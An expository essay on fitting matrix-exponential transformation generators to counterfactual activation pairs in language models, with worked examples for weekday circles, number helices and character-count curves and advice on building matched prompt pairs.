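# Fitting transformation generators to counterfactual activation pairs in language models

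## Activations, paired prompts and generators

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, turns each token of a prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector of numbers, updates that vector at each layer, and uses the result to predict the next token. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. Changing a single fact in the prompt, such as Monday to Wednesday, changes some of the activations. A transformation generator is a matrix that describes such a change as a continuous motion. The same matrix can produce the edit for one day forward, three days back or, in principle, half a day. Mathematicians have used generators since the nineteenth century to study rotations and other smooth symmetries, and vision researchers learned them from pairs of images in the 1990s. How well they describe the activations of a language model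 is still unsettled.

### The residual stream and the counterfactual pair

The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. At every layer an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier positions, adds its output to that vector, and then a small feed-forward network (the MLP) adds its own. With normalisation left out, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) has the two updates as

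h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The residual stream at any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier sublayers wrote. The Bau Lab, in its course notes, credits the idea to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. In experiments, a researcher can read the vector at a chosen layer, replace it or add something to it, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

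The prompts "On Monday, she missed her train." and "On Wednesday, she missed her train." differ only in the weekday. The template comes from *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), which studied how Llama-3.1-8B and two other models represent the days of the week. Running the model on both prompts and reading the activation at the weekday token, at the same layer each time, gives two vectors, h_Mon and h_Wed. They form a counterfactual pair with a step of +2 days. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the word "On" are identical in the two runs, and the weekday token is the first place where they can differ.

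Since everything else in the prompt stays the same, the difference h_Wed − h_Mon comes from the swapped word alone. However, it can reflect more than the two days' places in the calendar, because the words also differ in spelling, frequency and associations, such as what people tend to do on Mondays. Gupta and colleagues average the activations over many templates for each day and work with the seven resulting centroids. Averaging removes what is peculiar to one sentence but leaves these other differences between the words.

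### From small steps to a matrix exponential

Suppose that moving the date by a tiny amount t changes an activation h by about tAh, for some fixed matrix A. A small step then multiplies h by I + tA, where I is the identity matrix. To cover a larger amount, cut t into N equal pieces and apply the small step N times, which gives (I + (t/N)A)ᴺ h. As N grows, the product settles on the matrix exponential:

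exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2! + t³A³/3! + …

*Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception* (Rao and Ruderman, 1998) derives it this way for images, with their generator as A. The same object solves the differential equation dh/dt = Ah. *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space* (Connor and Rozell, 2019) takes this approach for the internal codes of autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it.

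For a language model, the hypothesis is that a single matrix A satisfies h_b ≈ exp(tA) h_a for every pair, where t is the pair's step. This is demanding because A has to work from every starting day and in every sentence.

The matrices exp(tA), for all real t, make up a one-parameter group, which means that

exp(sA) exp(tA) = exp((s+t)A).

Two multiples of the same matrix commute, so exp(sA) exp(tA) = exp((s + t)A), just as for ordinary numbers. Setting t = 0 in exp(tA) gives the identity, and exp(−tA) undoes exp(tA). Every exponential is therefore invertible, so no generator can describe an edit that erases information. For a real matrix A, the determinant of exp(A) is e raised to the trace of A, which is always positive. A reflection in a single direction has determinant −1, so it has no real generator.

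A Lie group is a group whose elements vary smoothly, such as the rotations of a plane. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes its Lie algebra as the tangent space at the identity, or informally, all the directions in which a transformation can move away from the identity. For plane rotations the Lie algebra contains only the multiples of one matrix, and for all invertible d × d matrices it contains every d × d matrix. The exponential maps elements of the algebra to elements of the group. The algebra is easier to work with because it is a vector space, so its members can be added and scaled freely, whereas the sum of two rotations is usually not a rotation.

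Suppose A is the generator for the date and B is the generator for a count. If their commutator, [A,B] = AB − BA, is zero, then exp(A+B) = exp(A) exp(B), and the order of the two edits makes no difference. Transformations can then be composed by adding their coefficients, a property that *MapFormer* (2025) uses in a transformer that learns maps of its surroundings. If the commutator is not zero, the order affects the result, and for small amounts s and t, exp(sA) exp(tB) and exp(tB) exp(sA) differ by about st[A,B].

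### One day as a seventh of a turn

The plane rotation shows all of this at a size that fits on paper. Let

J = [[0,−1],[1,0]].

Multiplying J by itself gives J² = −I. Hence J³ = −J, J⁴ = I, and so on round again, so the even powers in the exponential series contribute only multiples of I and the odd powers only multiples of J:

exp(φJ) = (1 − φ²/2! + φ⁴/4! − …) I + (φ − φ³/3! + …) J = cos φ I + sin φ J.

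The bracketed sums are the series for cosine and sine, so the result is the matrix [[cos φ, −sin φ],[sin φ, cos φ]], which rotates the plane by the angle φ. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) writes out every line of the derivation.

Suppose Monday is at the point (1, 0) and each day is a rotation by a seventh of a full turn, 2π/7 or about 51.4°. With t measured in days, the generator is A = (2π/7)J.

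| Days t | Turn | exp(tA) applied to Monday | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | (0.623, 0.782) | Tuesday |
| 2 | 102.9° | (−0.223, 0.975) | Wednesday |
| 7 | 360° | (1, 0) | Monday |
| −1 | −51.4° | (0.623, −0.782) | Sunday |
| 0.5 | 25.7° | (0.901, 0.434) | none |

Squaring the one-day matrix [[0.623, −0.782], [0.782, 0.623]] gives the two-day matrix without a new fit. Its top left entry is −0.223 (0.623² − 0.782²), and the entry below that is 0.975. Applying the one-day matrix seven times gives the identity exactly, so steps of +2 and −5 are the same edit, as they should be for weekdays.

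I + A is a poor approximation to the exponential for a step as large as one day. One application stretches the vector by a factor of 1.34 and turns it by only 42°. After seven applications, the vector for Monday is almost eight times its original length and about 67° short of its original direction.

The example extends to real activations, which have thousands of coordinates. If the columns of a d × 2 matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the weekdays, the generator (2π/7)UJUᵀ rotates the part of the activation inside that plane and leaves the rest unchanged, including any information there about the missed train. Some language models represent weekdays on such a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, fitted a linear map from the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to the points (cos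 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7), where α is the number of the day, and changed the models' answers to weekday sums by editing the position on that circle. The days are unevenly spaced, though. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured angles between 44.33° and 59.81° from one weekday centroid to the next, so a constant rotation of 51.4° misses some single-day steps by up to about 8°.

### A difference vector as a special generator

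The usual, simpler way to edit an activation is to add a fixed vector. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) traces the practice to word embeddings, where some relations between words showed up as a nearly constant offset, h_b − h_a ≈ v. Today's steering vectors are the same kind of offset. A common method subtracts the mean activation over one set of prompts from the mean over a contrasting set, then adds the difference while the model runs.

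Adding v looks like a rival to the generator, since exp(tA) always sends the zero vector to itself and addition does not. The two become one once the activation carries an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Write the extended activation as (h, 1) and let

N = [[0, v],[0, 0]],

where the upper left 0 stands for a d × d block of zeros and v fills the last column. Then N² = 0, the series stops after two terms, and exp(tN) = I + tN. Applied to (h, 1), it gives (h + tv, 1). Steering with strength t is therefore the same operation as running the generator N for the amount t.

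The wider form [[B, b],[0, 0]] covers motions that combine rotation and translation. It also covers rotation at rate ω about a centre m other than zero, with B = ωJ and b = −ωJm. This is useful because a model's weekday activations may not be centred on the zero vector. Two difference vectors always commute. A rotation with generator A and a difference vector v have the commutator [[0, Av],[0, 0]], which is zero only if v has no component in the plane that A rotates.

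Repeatedly adding a nonzero difference vector v cannot return an activation h to its starting point, because seven additions give h + 7v. In the worked example, the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.377, 0.782), the step from Tuesday to Wednesday is (−0.846, 0.193), and all seven steps around the week sum to zero. The constant vector that best fits these steps by least squares is therefore the zero vector, which leaves the activation unchanged. Connor and Rozell make the corresponding point about autoencoders, where straight paths cannot represent a transformation that returns to its start, such as an object turning through a full circle. For years or counts, which do not cycle, a difference vector may do as well as any matrix.

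### What one matrix offers over a list of edits

Seven days give 42 ordered pairs of distinct days, and a researcher could store a separate difference vector for each. All 42 differences can be computed from the seven centroids, which take only 28,672 numbers at a width of 4,096. An unrestricted generator at that width has 16.8 million entries. A generator saves space only when it has structure, as the plane rotation does with its two vectors and one angle.

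The argument for using a generator is that its edits obey the group law. A two-day edit followed by a three-day edit equals the five-day edit, and every edit has an inverse. The same formula also gives fractional steps. For testing, it is more useful that a generator fitted to pairs one and two days apart also determines the three-day edit, because a held-out pair can then show that the prediction is wrong. A list of separate edits gives no prediction for a step it does not contain. Culpepper and Olshausen (2009) draw the same contrast for images in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, where they say that methods that only place the training points on a surface, with no function for moving along it, amount to a "lookup table".

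Early evidence that learned generators can deliver these things comes from images. Rao and Ruderman made 50,000 pairs of random one-dimensional images, each 20 pixels long, and shifted the second image of each pair half a pixel to the left or right. Fitting the full exponential ran into many local minima, so they kept only its first-order term and alternated between estimating the shift x for each pair and adjusting the generator G. The learned matrix was close to the analytically derived one, up to a scale factor. The scale is undetermined when the algorithm isn't given the size of the shift, because the data then fix only the product xG. With counterfactual prompts, the experimenter knows the step, which fixes the scale. When they put the learned matrix back into the exponential, they could estimate much larger shifts than those in training. For example, they estimated a true shift of 9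 pixels as 8.98, after searching from several starting points. However, the images were synthetic, smooth and periodic by construction, and the half-pixel training shifts were very small. Changing Monday to Tuesday in a prompt may not be a small step in the same sense.

Culpepper and Olshausen learned a dictionary of generators from natural video, with each pair of frames using only a few of them. They tested it on small patches of unseen video by extending the estimated motion five frames ahead. The predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 7, compared with 5 for the first-order approximation and 1 for assuming that nothing moved. In a simpler demonstration, with a diagonal line in two positions, they set t to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and obtained plausible frames in between. Anyone can check these frames by eye, but there is no equivalent check for an activation vector halfway between Monday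 and Tuesday.

Applying the method to language models raises three concerns. The first is identifiability, because different generators can fit the same pairs equally well. For example, a generator that adds a full turn to each day's 51.4° rotation agrees with the original at every whole day (aliasing). The second is computation, because fitting repeatedly evaluates the exponential of a large matrix and its derivatives. According to Culpepper and Olshausen, the work per evaluation scales between the square and the cube of the width. The third is whether intermediate values mean anything. The matrix exp(A/2) produces a vector between two days whether or not the model uses such a vector, and Gupta and colleagues present evidence that the model doesn't use one for weekdays.

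## Constructing pairs that differ only in a date or a count

A fitted generator captures whatever changed between the two prompts of each pair. If prompts about later days are also one token longer, the generator will capture length along with time, and the fit won't show that the two are mixed. Building pairs therefore mostly means deciding what has to stay the same and checking that it did.

### A grid of 1,680 prompts

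A template can have two slots, as in "On {day}, she packed {count} boxes." Seven weekdays and the twelve counts from two to thirteen fill it in 84 ways, so 20 such templates give 1,680 prompts. Each template should suit every day about equally well. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 day-neutral templates with a slot for only the day, which gave them 140 prompts.

Both members of a pair come from the same template. Counting each pair once, whichever prompt comes first, the grid yields:

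| What differs | Pairs per template | Pairs in 20 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 252 | 5,040 |
| Count only | 462 | 9,240 |
| Day and count | 2,772 | 55,440 |

With seven days and twelve counts, each template gives 252 pairs that differ only in the day (21 pairs of days at each count) and 462 that differ only in the count (66 pairs of counts for each day). Any two days and two counts form a rectangle of four prompts, and the prompts on each diagonal differ in both, which gives 2,772 more pairs. A researcher can use a rectangle to compare the change from Monday to Wednesday at four boxes with the same change at nine. If the two differ greatly, no single date edit will work for both.

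These totals overstate how much data there is. All the pairs come from 1,680 activations, and in each set of 21 day pairs, six of the differences determine the other fifteen.

The choice of token position can shrink the data much further. In this template the day comes before the count, so the weekday token cannot attend to the count. The activation at the weekday token is therefore the same for all twelve counts, and only 420 of the 5,040 day pairs are distinct. To study the day and the count together, the researcher has to read activations at a token that follows both, such as "boxes" or the full stop.

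The layer matters most when the prompt asks a question. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what day is three days after Friday?" They searched for small subspaces of the activation at the final token, swapped their contents between prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping the stated day or the offset succeeded over 95% of the time. After that MLP, these swaps worked much less well, but swapping the result succeeded. So a pair of final-token activations that encodes two starting days at one layer can encode two answers soon after. Raising the stated day by one also has the same effect on the answer as raising the offset by one, so a date generator and a count generator fitted in late layers could be the same matrix. The sentence about boxes avoids this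 problem because the model doesn't have to work anything out from the day or the count.

Once the template, values, layer and position are fixed, one run per prompt is enough to record every activation. Each pair is then labeled with its step. For counts, the step is the plain difference, from −11 to +11. Large steps are rare, since each template and day give eleven pairs that differ by 1 but only one that differs by 11. For weekdays, the natural label is the difference modulo 7, but modular labels aren't right everywhere. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems at layer 18, the sums 9 and 21 produced different outputs, although both stand for September. A step of +12 months is therefore not the identity at that layer and position, and the label should be the plain difference between the sums.

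Pairs read at an answer position also need a check that the model answered correctly. Engels and colleagues tested every combination of a starting weekday and a duration of one to seven days, and Llama 3 8B answered only 29 of the 49 questions correctly, compared with 143 of 144 for months. Feucht and colleagues found that most of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, for durations of up to one cycle, came from questions that pass the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. Discarding the failures therefore tends to remove the pairs that distinguish a circle from a line.

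The last step is to split the data into fitting and test sets. Each activation belongs to 83 pairs, so splitting the pairs at random puts the same vectors in both sets. The data has to be split by template and by value instead. Setting aside four templates, one weekday and two counts leaves 960 prompts for fitting, which form 2,400 day-only pairs. Any centroids used in the fit should come from those prompts alone.

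### What else changes with the day or the count

Token identity is the hardest confound to remove, because editing the date at the weekday token always changes the word too. The model's predicted output can cause a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues found that the seven day names received 73.9% of the next-token probability at the answer position of weekday questions, compared with 2.1% at the end of their neutral sentences. An activation at the answer position may therefore partly represent the next word.

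Reading activations at a later token that is the same in both prompts removes the first problem, but may also lose the signal. In web text, Gupta and colleagues could identify the day almost perfectly at the weekday token. At later tokens, their accuracy was near chance at most layers, and the ring of weekdays shrank to about a tenth of its radius. Templates where predicting the later text requires the day should preserve the signal better than ones that mention the day in passing.

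Another remedy is to change a hidden value while keeping the visible token fixed, as *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does. For each visible token, the study takes the difference between the mean activations for two hidden values, then keeps the 16 leading directions of these differences at layer 12. Its controls apply edits of the same rank in a random subspace or in the directions perpendicular to the chosen ones. A version for dates could compare "Today is Monday. She leaves tomorrow." with "Today is Wednesday. She leaves tomorrow." and read the activations at "tomorrow". The word is the same in both prompts, but the day it refers to is two days later in the second.

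Changing a count can also change the number of tokens, because some tokenisers store 12 as one token and others split it into the digits 1 and 2. If 9 becomes 12 and splits, no single token holds the new count, and every later token moves one place to the right. Researchers can write counts as words, as Engels and colleagues did for durations, but they still have to check how the tokeniser handles each word. They can also use the counts 10 to 21, which all have two digits, and read the activations at the noun that follows.

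The prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens where possible, because transformers encode each token's position and an activation can change simply because a word moved. All seven weekday names are single tokens in the three models that Gupta and colleagues used, and in one experiment they made every time or weather phrase exactly two tokens long. Where lengths can't match, inserting a neutral word such as "then" into otherwise unchanged prompts gives an estimate of the effect of a one-position shift.

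Grammar can change with the number too. One box becomes two boxes, "was" becomes "were", and "a" becomes "an" before eight and eleven. The grid above avoids these changes by starting at two, using a past-tense verb that doesn't change and putting no article before the number. If the count of one matters, testing it separately is better than letting a single unusual value distort the fit.

Plausibility is harder to hold fixed, because a sentence about a bank opening becomes less likely when the day changes to Sunday, as does one about eating breakfasts when the count reaches thirteen. The model's own probability for each sentence is a rough measure of plausibility. If that probability rises or falls with the step in date or count, the template should be dropped. Template choice cannot remove a day's own associations, such as the link between weekends and leisure.

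Matched edits that leave the date or count unchanged show how much the activation changes from editing alone. Gupta and colleagues placed clock times before the weekday, which rotated the weekday's activation around the ring by at most 6.30°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by about the same amount. Without that comparison, the small rotation would have looked like evidence that the ring encodes the hour. In the grid above, replacing "boxes" with another noun of the same token length serves as the same kind of control. A date edit that changes the activation no more than the noun swap does is a poor basis for a generator.

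### Individual prompts or centroids

A researcher can pair the activations from individual prompts, or first average each day's activations across templates and pair the resulting centroids. With 20 templates, averaging reduces independent variation between sentences by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20. If every day uses the same templates, averaging first doesn't change the estimated difference vector, because the difference between two centroids exactly equals the average of the individual differences.

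A matrix, however, has to act correctly on the whole activation, including the part about packing boxes. Seven weekday centroids give only seven vectors in a space that may have 4,096 dimensions. The full grid has 84 centroids, one for each day and count, but if the effects of day and count simply add, all 84 lie in a space of at most 18 dimensions: one for the overall mean, six for the days and eleven for the counts. Centroids clearly provide very few independent directions for fitting a matrix, though how many pairs would be enough is a separate question.

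Averaging also hides how the edit varies between contexts. Suppose the context shifts the whole ring of weekdays without rotating it, as Gupta and colleagues found for much of the variation in web text. A generator that rotates about the average centre will then rotate the shift too. For a one-day step, the resulting error is 2 sin(π/7), or about 0.87, times the part of the shift that lies in the weekday plane. These errors average out in the centroids, so the fit looks perfect there, and they are visible only in individual prompts. A difference vector avoids this error but needs a separate value for each starting day.

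Two papers can also use the same name for centroids computed differently. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reduced the layer-28 activations to 64 dimensions and then grouped questions by their answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contributed to the Wednesday centroid. Gupta and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that contain the word Wednesday, so there is no reason to expect a generator fitted to one set of centroids to work on the other.

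Centroids seem to me the right place to look for a pattern and the wrong place to test one.

### Testing whether the edits share a subspace

Before fitting any generator, it makes sense to ask whether the edits have enough in common to support one. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes a procedure for this that can end in a refusal. His interest is in social science, where a researcher might want to change how respectful a letter is and leave the rest alone. The starting point is a set of m minimal edit pairs, for which he computes the activation differences Δh₁, …, Δhₘ and the matrix

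S = (1/m) Σ Δhⱼ Δhⱼᵀ.

The k leading eigenvectors of S, with k typically between 1 and 10, form the columns of a matrix U and span what Sood calls the concept-tangent subspace. Any activation splits into h = Uz + r, where z holds the concept's coordinates and r is the component perpendicular to the subspace. Sood also proposes edits of the form h + UBUᵀ(h − μ), which do not change r. If U spans the weekday plane and B is a plane rotation minus the identity, the edit is a rotation about μ of the kind that a plane generator produces.

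Four groups of diagnostics decide whether to trust U:

- Low rank: the first k eigenvalues should account for most of the total, and projecting a difference onto U should lose little of it.
- Stability: random halves of the pairs, and separate groups of templates, should give nearly the same subspace.
- Alignment: movement along the leading direction should follow the intended change, by sign and by correlation with a score for the concept.
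- Entanglement: projections onto U should not track changes in length, sentiment or perplexity (how surprising the model finds the text), and the subspace should not coincide with that of another concept.

The outcome is a clean subspace, a noisy one that supports only exploratory claims, or none. Sood gives no numerical thresholds and reports no experiments, so we don't know how often real concepts pass.

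The alignment test would also need changing for weekdays. On a circle, moving one day forward raises the leading coordinate from some starting days and lowers it from others, so even a clean weekday plane would fail a test based on the sign of one coordinate. Comparing the angle of rotation in the plane with the number of days moved would fix this. Counts don't cycle, so the original test is a sensible first check for them.

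### A study of single semantic edits

*Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* (Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) describes a similar experiment, but with changes of meaning that have no numerical step. Each example has a premise, such as "The company hired three new engineers last month", and a hypothesis that follows from it, "The company hired new engineers." One edit turns the hypothesis into a contradiction ("did not hire") or into something the premise leaves open ("hired new designers"). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 300 pairs for each of six operations, 1,800 in all. It was instructed to write natural sentences with the intended label and exactly one change of meaning. The same model checked its pairs against these rules, and a later automated check covered only the format of the records.

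The researchers subtracted one final-token activation from the other in each pair, using four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and kept four leading directions for each operation. A linear classifier using projections onto these directions identified the operation with 84.8% to 99.9% accuracy at the best layer of each model and component, compared with 16.7% by chance.

Factors other than the operation probably explain much of that success. Three of the operations always produce contradictions and the other three always produce neutral pairs, and label-related directions accounted for 87.8% of the variance in the differences. When Aljaafari and colleagues compared only operations with the same label, average accuracy fell to 53.9% for contradictions and 65.5% for neutral pairs, where chance is 33.3%. Some signal specific to the operation remains, but it is much weaker than the headline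 figures suggest. Length is also a confound, because the median hypothesis grew from six tokens to eight under negation and from nine to eleven under abstraction, while three other operations left the median unchanged. For the MLP outputs of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy peaked at 95.9% in layer 1 of 36, which is early for a distinction of meaning, so surface cues are probably part of the explanation.

The causal tests scaled an operation's average difference to a chosen strength, added it to activations from unedited examples, and counted how often the model switched to the intended label. This worked in three of the four models, though unevenly. At the best layer and strength, it switched 96% of the negation examples in Phi-3 but 6% in Qwen2.5-3B. Almost nothing switched in Gemma-4B, although the classifier had reached 99.9% on that model. A classifier can separate a set of edits almost perfectly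 even when no direction in the activations reproduces any of them.

Subtracting the same direction from edited examples, to restore the original label, switched labels at different rates than adding it. In Phi-3, the rate fell from 96% to 28% for negation and rose from 58% to 100% for abstraction. This asymmetry is weak evidence against generators, even though exp(−tA) undoes exp(tA) by construction, because whether a label switches also depends on how close the example already was to the boundary between the two labels. With date and count pairs, the researcher can measure the error directly in both directions by comparing the edited activation with the one recorded from the other prompt.

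## The generators implied by circles and helices in number and date representations

Researchers have found how several language models arrange weekdays, months and numbers, and each arrangement limits the possible generators before any are fitted. If exp(A) maps the activation for each value to the activation for the next, every coordinate must follow a formula built from powers, exponentials and sine or cosine waves along the sequence. Circles and helices satisfy this condition, but many other smooth curves do not.

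### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues found circles of dates in two ways. They first used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, each in a different group. They found circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B with the same method. Second, they ran Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At many layers, the activations at the weekday or month token formed a circle when projected onto their two directions of greatest variation, for example at layer 30 of Mistral for weekdays and layer 5 of Llama for months.

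If the twelve months are equally spaced around a circle, the implied generator is (2π/12)J in the plane of the circle, which rotates by 30° per month. A shift of three months is then a 90° rotation, and a shift of six months reverses the sign of both coordinates. In the autoencoder reconstructions, the circle's radius varies with the overall strength of the signal, so the shape is closer to a cone. A rotation about the cone's axis still works because it turns points at every radius by the same angle.

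In the weekday edits mentioned earlier, Engels and colleagues worked within the five leading directions at the weekday token. They inserted the exact circle point for another day and set everything outside the circle to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect weakened around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. When they tried a grid of positions inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, the answer changed with the angle.

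The choice of plane matters when using one generator at several layers. Engels and colleagues scored their edits by the original answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) minus the target's, so lower is better. A plane they fitted directly at layer 8 of Mistral scored −2.58 there but 0.03 at layer 6. The autoencoder's plane scored −2.01 at layer 8 and −2.32 at layer 6.

All these edits set the new day from its label and discard the rest of the activation. A generator has to start from the Monday activation that the model produced and change the day while preserving other content, such as the missed train. The experiments therefore support the claim that the model represents the day on a circle, but they give little evidence about whether exp(kA) works as an edit. Engels and colleagues also observed that phrases such as "very late" shift a weekday's representation towards that of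 a neighbouring day, though Gupta and colleagues dispute that this shift encodes the time of day.

### The number helix and its block generator

Number representations involve more than one circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which all use a single token for each number from 0 to 99. In GPT-J, after layer 0, the position along the leading direction of variation increases almost linearly from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform over the numbers up to 360 also shows strong components with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

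Their model of the activation for the number a, with the average activation c written out, is

h(a) ≈ c + C B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos πa, sin πa, cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(πa/5), sin(πa/5), cos(πa/50), sin(πa/50)).

Each column of C is the direction in activation space that corresponds to one of the nine functions. C was fitted by linear regression after the activations were reduced to 100 dimensions. One circle plus the straight coordinate is an ordinary helix, and the version with four circles is called a generalised helix.

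The generator follows from the formula. When a becomes a + k, the first coordinate grows by k, and the angle in the plane of period T grows by 2πk/T. A shift isn't a linear map, so the vector needs the constant coordinate that turned a difference vector into a generator earlier. With the coordinates in the order (a, 1, cos πa, sin πa, …), the generator has five 2 × 2 blocks on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

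G = diag( [[0,1],[0,0]], πJ, (2π/5)J, (π/5)J, (π/50)J ).

Each block has its own exponential, so

exp(kG) = diag( [[1,k],[0,1]], R(πk), R(2πk/5), R(πk/5), R(πk/50) ),

where R(φ) = exp(φJ) is the plane rotation by φ. For k = 3 the blocks are

[[1, 3],[0, 1]]

[[−1, 0],[0, −1]]

[[−0.809, 0.588],[−0.588, −0.809]]

[[−0.309, −0.951],[0.951, −0.309]]

[[0.982, −0.187],[0.187, 0.982]].

Applied to the number 4, they give the coordinates of 7:

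| Coordinates | Effect of +3 | At 4 | At 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Period 2 | turn by 180° | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | turn by 216° | (0.309, −0.951) | (−0.809, 0.588) |
| Period 10 | turn by 108° | (−0.809, 0.588) | (−0.309, −0.951) |
| Period 100 | turn by 10.8° | (0.969, 0.249) | (0.905, 0.426) |

Adding 1 would rotate the short-period planes by large angles and the period-100 plane only slightly. Adding 10 would leave the coordinates in the planes of period 2, 5 and 10 unchanged, so only the linear coordinate and the coordinates in the period-100 plane would change.

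To edit a real activation h, a researcher estimates its coordinates as B = C⁺(h − c), where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C (its least-squares inverse). Applying exp(kG) to B, with the constant coordinate attached, gives new coordinates B′, and the edited activation is h + C(B′ − B). The edit doesn't change the part of h perpendicular to the columns of C. At GPT-J's width of 4,096, C has only 36,864 entries.

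The function sin πa is zero at every whole number, so the period-2 plane reduces to one coordinate that flips sign at each odd step, and a sign flip of a single coordinate has no real generator. The columns of C are mostly perpendicular but differ in length, and the period-100 sine overlaps with the linear direction, so the circles can become ellipses in activation space. The generator still works on these ellipses, but it no longer preserves lengths, and noise can leak from the linear coordinate into the period-100 plane.

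Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix causally. They ran an addition prompt with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that token with the helix's value for the right number, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose. At the best layer of GPT-J it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for its first nine principal components (the directions of greatest variation), and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix still outperformed the principal components when they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, and a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no effect. These results make it hard to dismiss the waves as an artefact of a flexible formula.

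The helix did less well outside addition and subtraction. For multiplying by 1.5 it scored 5.16, against 6.65 for the principal components, and it also did worse on integer division and on solving x − a = 0. So the nine functions leave out some information about numbers that other tasks use. The fit also stops at 99, because GPT-J's leading direction jumps at 100, so a +3 edit starting from 98 would leave the fitted range.

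A difference vector along the linear coordinate is too imprecise to add numbers reliably. A straight line fits the first 50 principal components with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be perfect), but when Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers by adding their positions on that line, fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 came out closest to the right answer. GPT-J got more than 80% right. The line's errors are small overall but large compared with the distance from one number to the next, while the short-period circles place neighbouring numbers far apart.

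### A curve for character counts

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model represents the number of characters already in the current line, a count that never appears in the text as a number. The model must estimate this count to predict the next token when prose has a fixed line width. They wrapped texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Claude 3.5 Haiku's layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so good linear prediction doesn't mean that the activations lie on a line.

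They then changed the count the model acts on by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. They did this at the end of a 42-character line, at three adjacent early layers and the last two tokens. Changing the activation only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is closer to what a generator does than the weekday test is, because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, but it still uses a separate difference vector for each pair of counts.

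A generator with constant rotation speeds may fit the curve poorly. A rotation preserves angles, so the activations for 10 and 20 characters would have to be exactly as similar as those for 110 and 120. But the model's features for character count respond to wider ranges as the count grows, which suggests that large counts lie closer together. Measuring the step on a compressed scale, such as the difference in logarithms, might make the spacing even. Small steps are also a poor choice because classifiers trained to read the count from activations had a typical error of 5 characters.

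The same study has the best evidence here that a model itself applies something like a shift. An attention head compares two positions by passing one activation through a query matrix and the other through a key matrix, then taking the inner product. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the previous line's width, at a small offset. Before the matrices are applied, the best match pairs each count with the equal width and has a cosine similarity of about 0.25. Afterwards, it pairs each count with a slightly larger width and the similarity is close to 1. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, because a single head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

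A head's offset is fixed in the weights, though, and its map connects two different curves. To show that the model uses a generator for counts, someone would have to find that the heads' maps are exponentials of multiples of one matrix.

exp(A) also shouldn't be read as what the model does when it sees one more character. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to output as many tokens as they had just seen. The recurrent networks, which carry one state from token to token, developed a count that went up and then down. The two-layer transformers mostly recomputed the answer from the earlier tokens at every step. In Haiku, too, attention heads build the count by adding up contributions from across the line, and five heads in layer 0 already predict it with an R² of 0.93.

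### The same numbers in other coordinates

Even if a good generator exists for a model's numbers, the matrix may have to be different when the numbers are produced in another way. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared sums and differences presented as text and as images in Gemma4-12B-it. For each of the four combinations, they trained a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, just before the answer, so that swapping its contents between two prompts would swap the answers. The swap produced the complete intended answer in 69.3% to 86.2% of cases.

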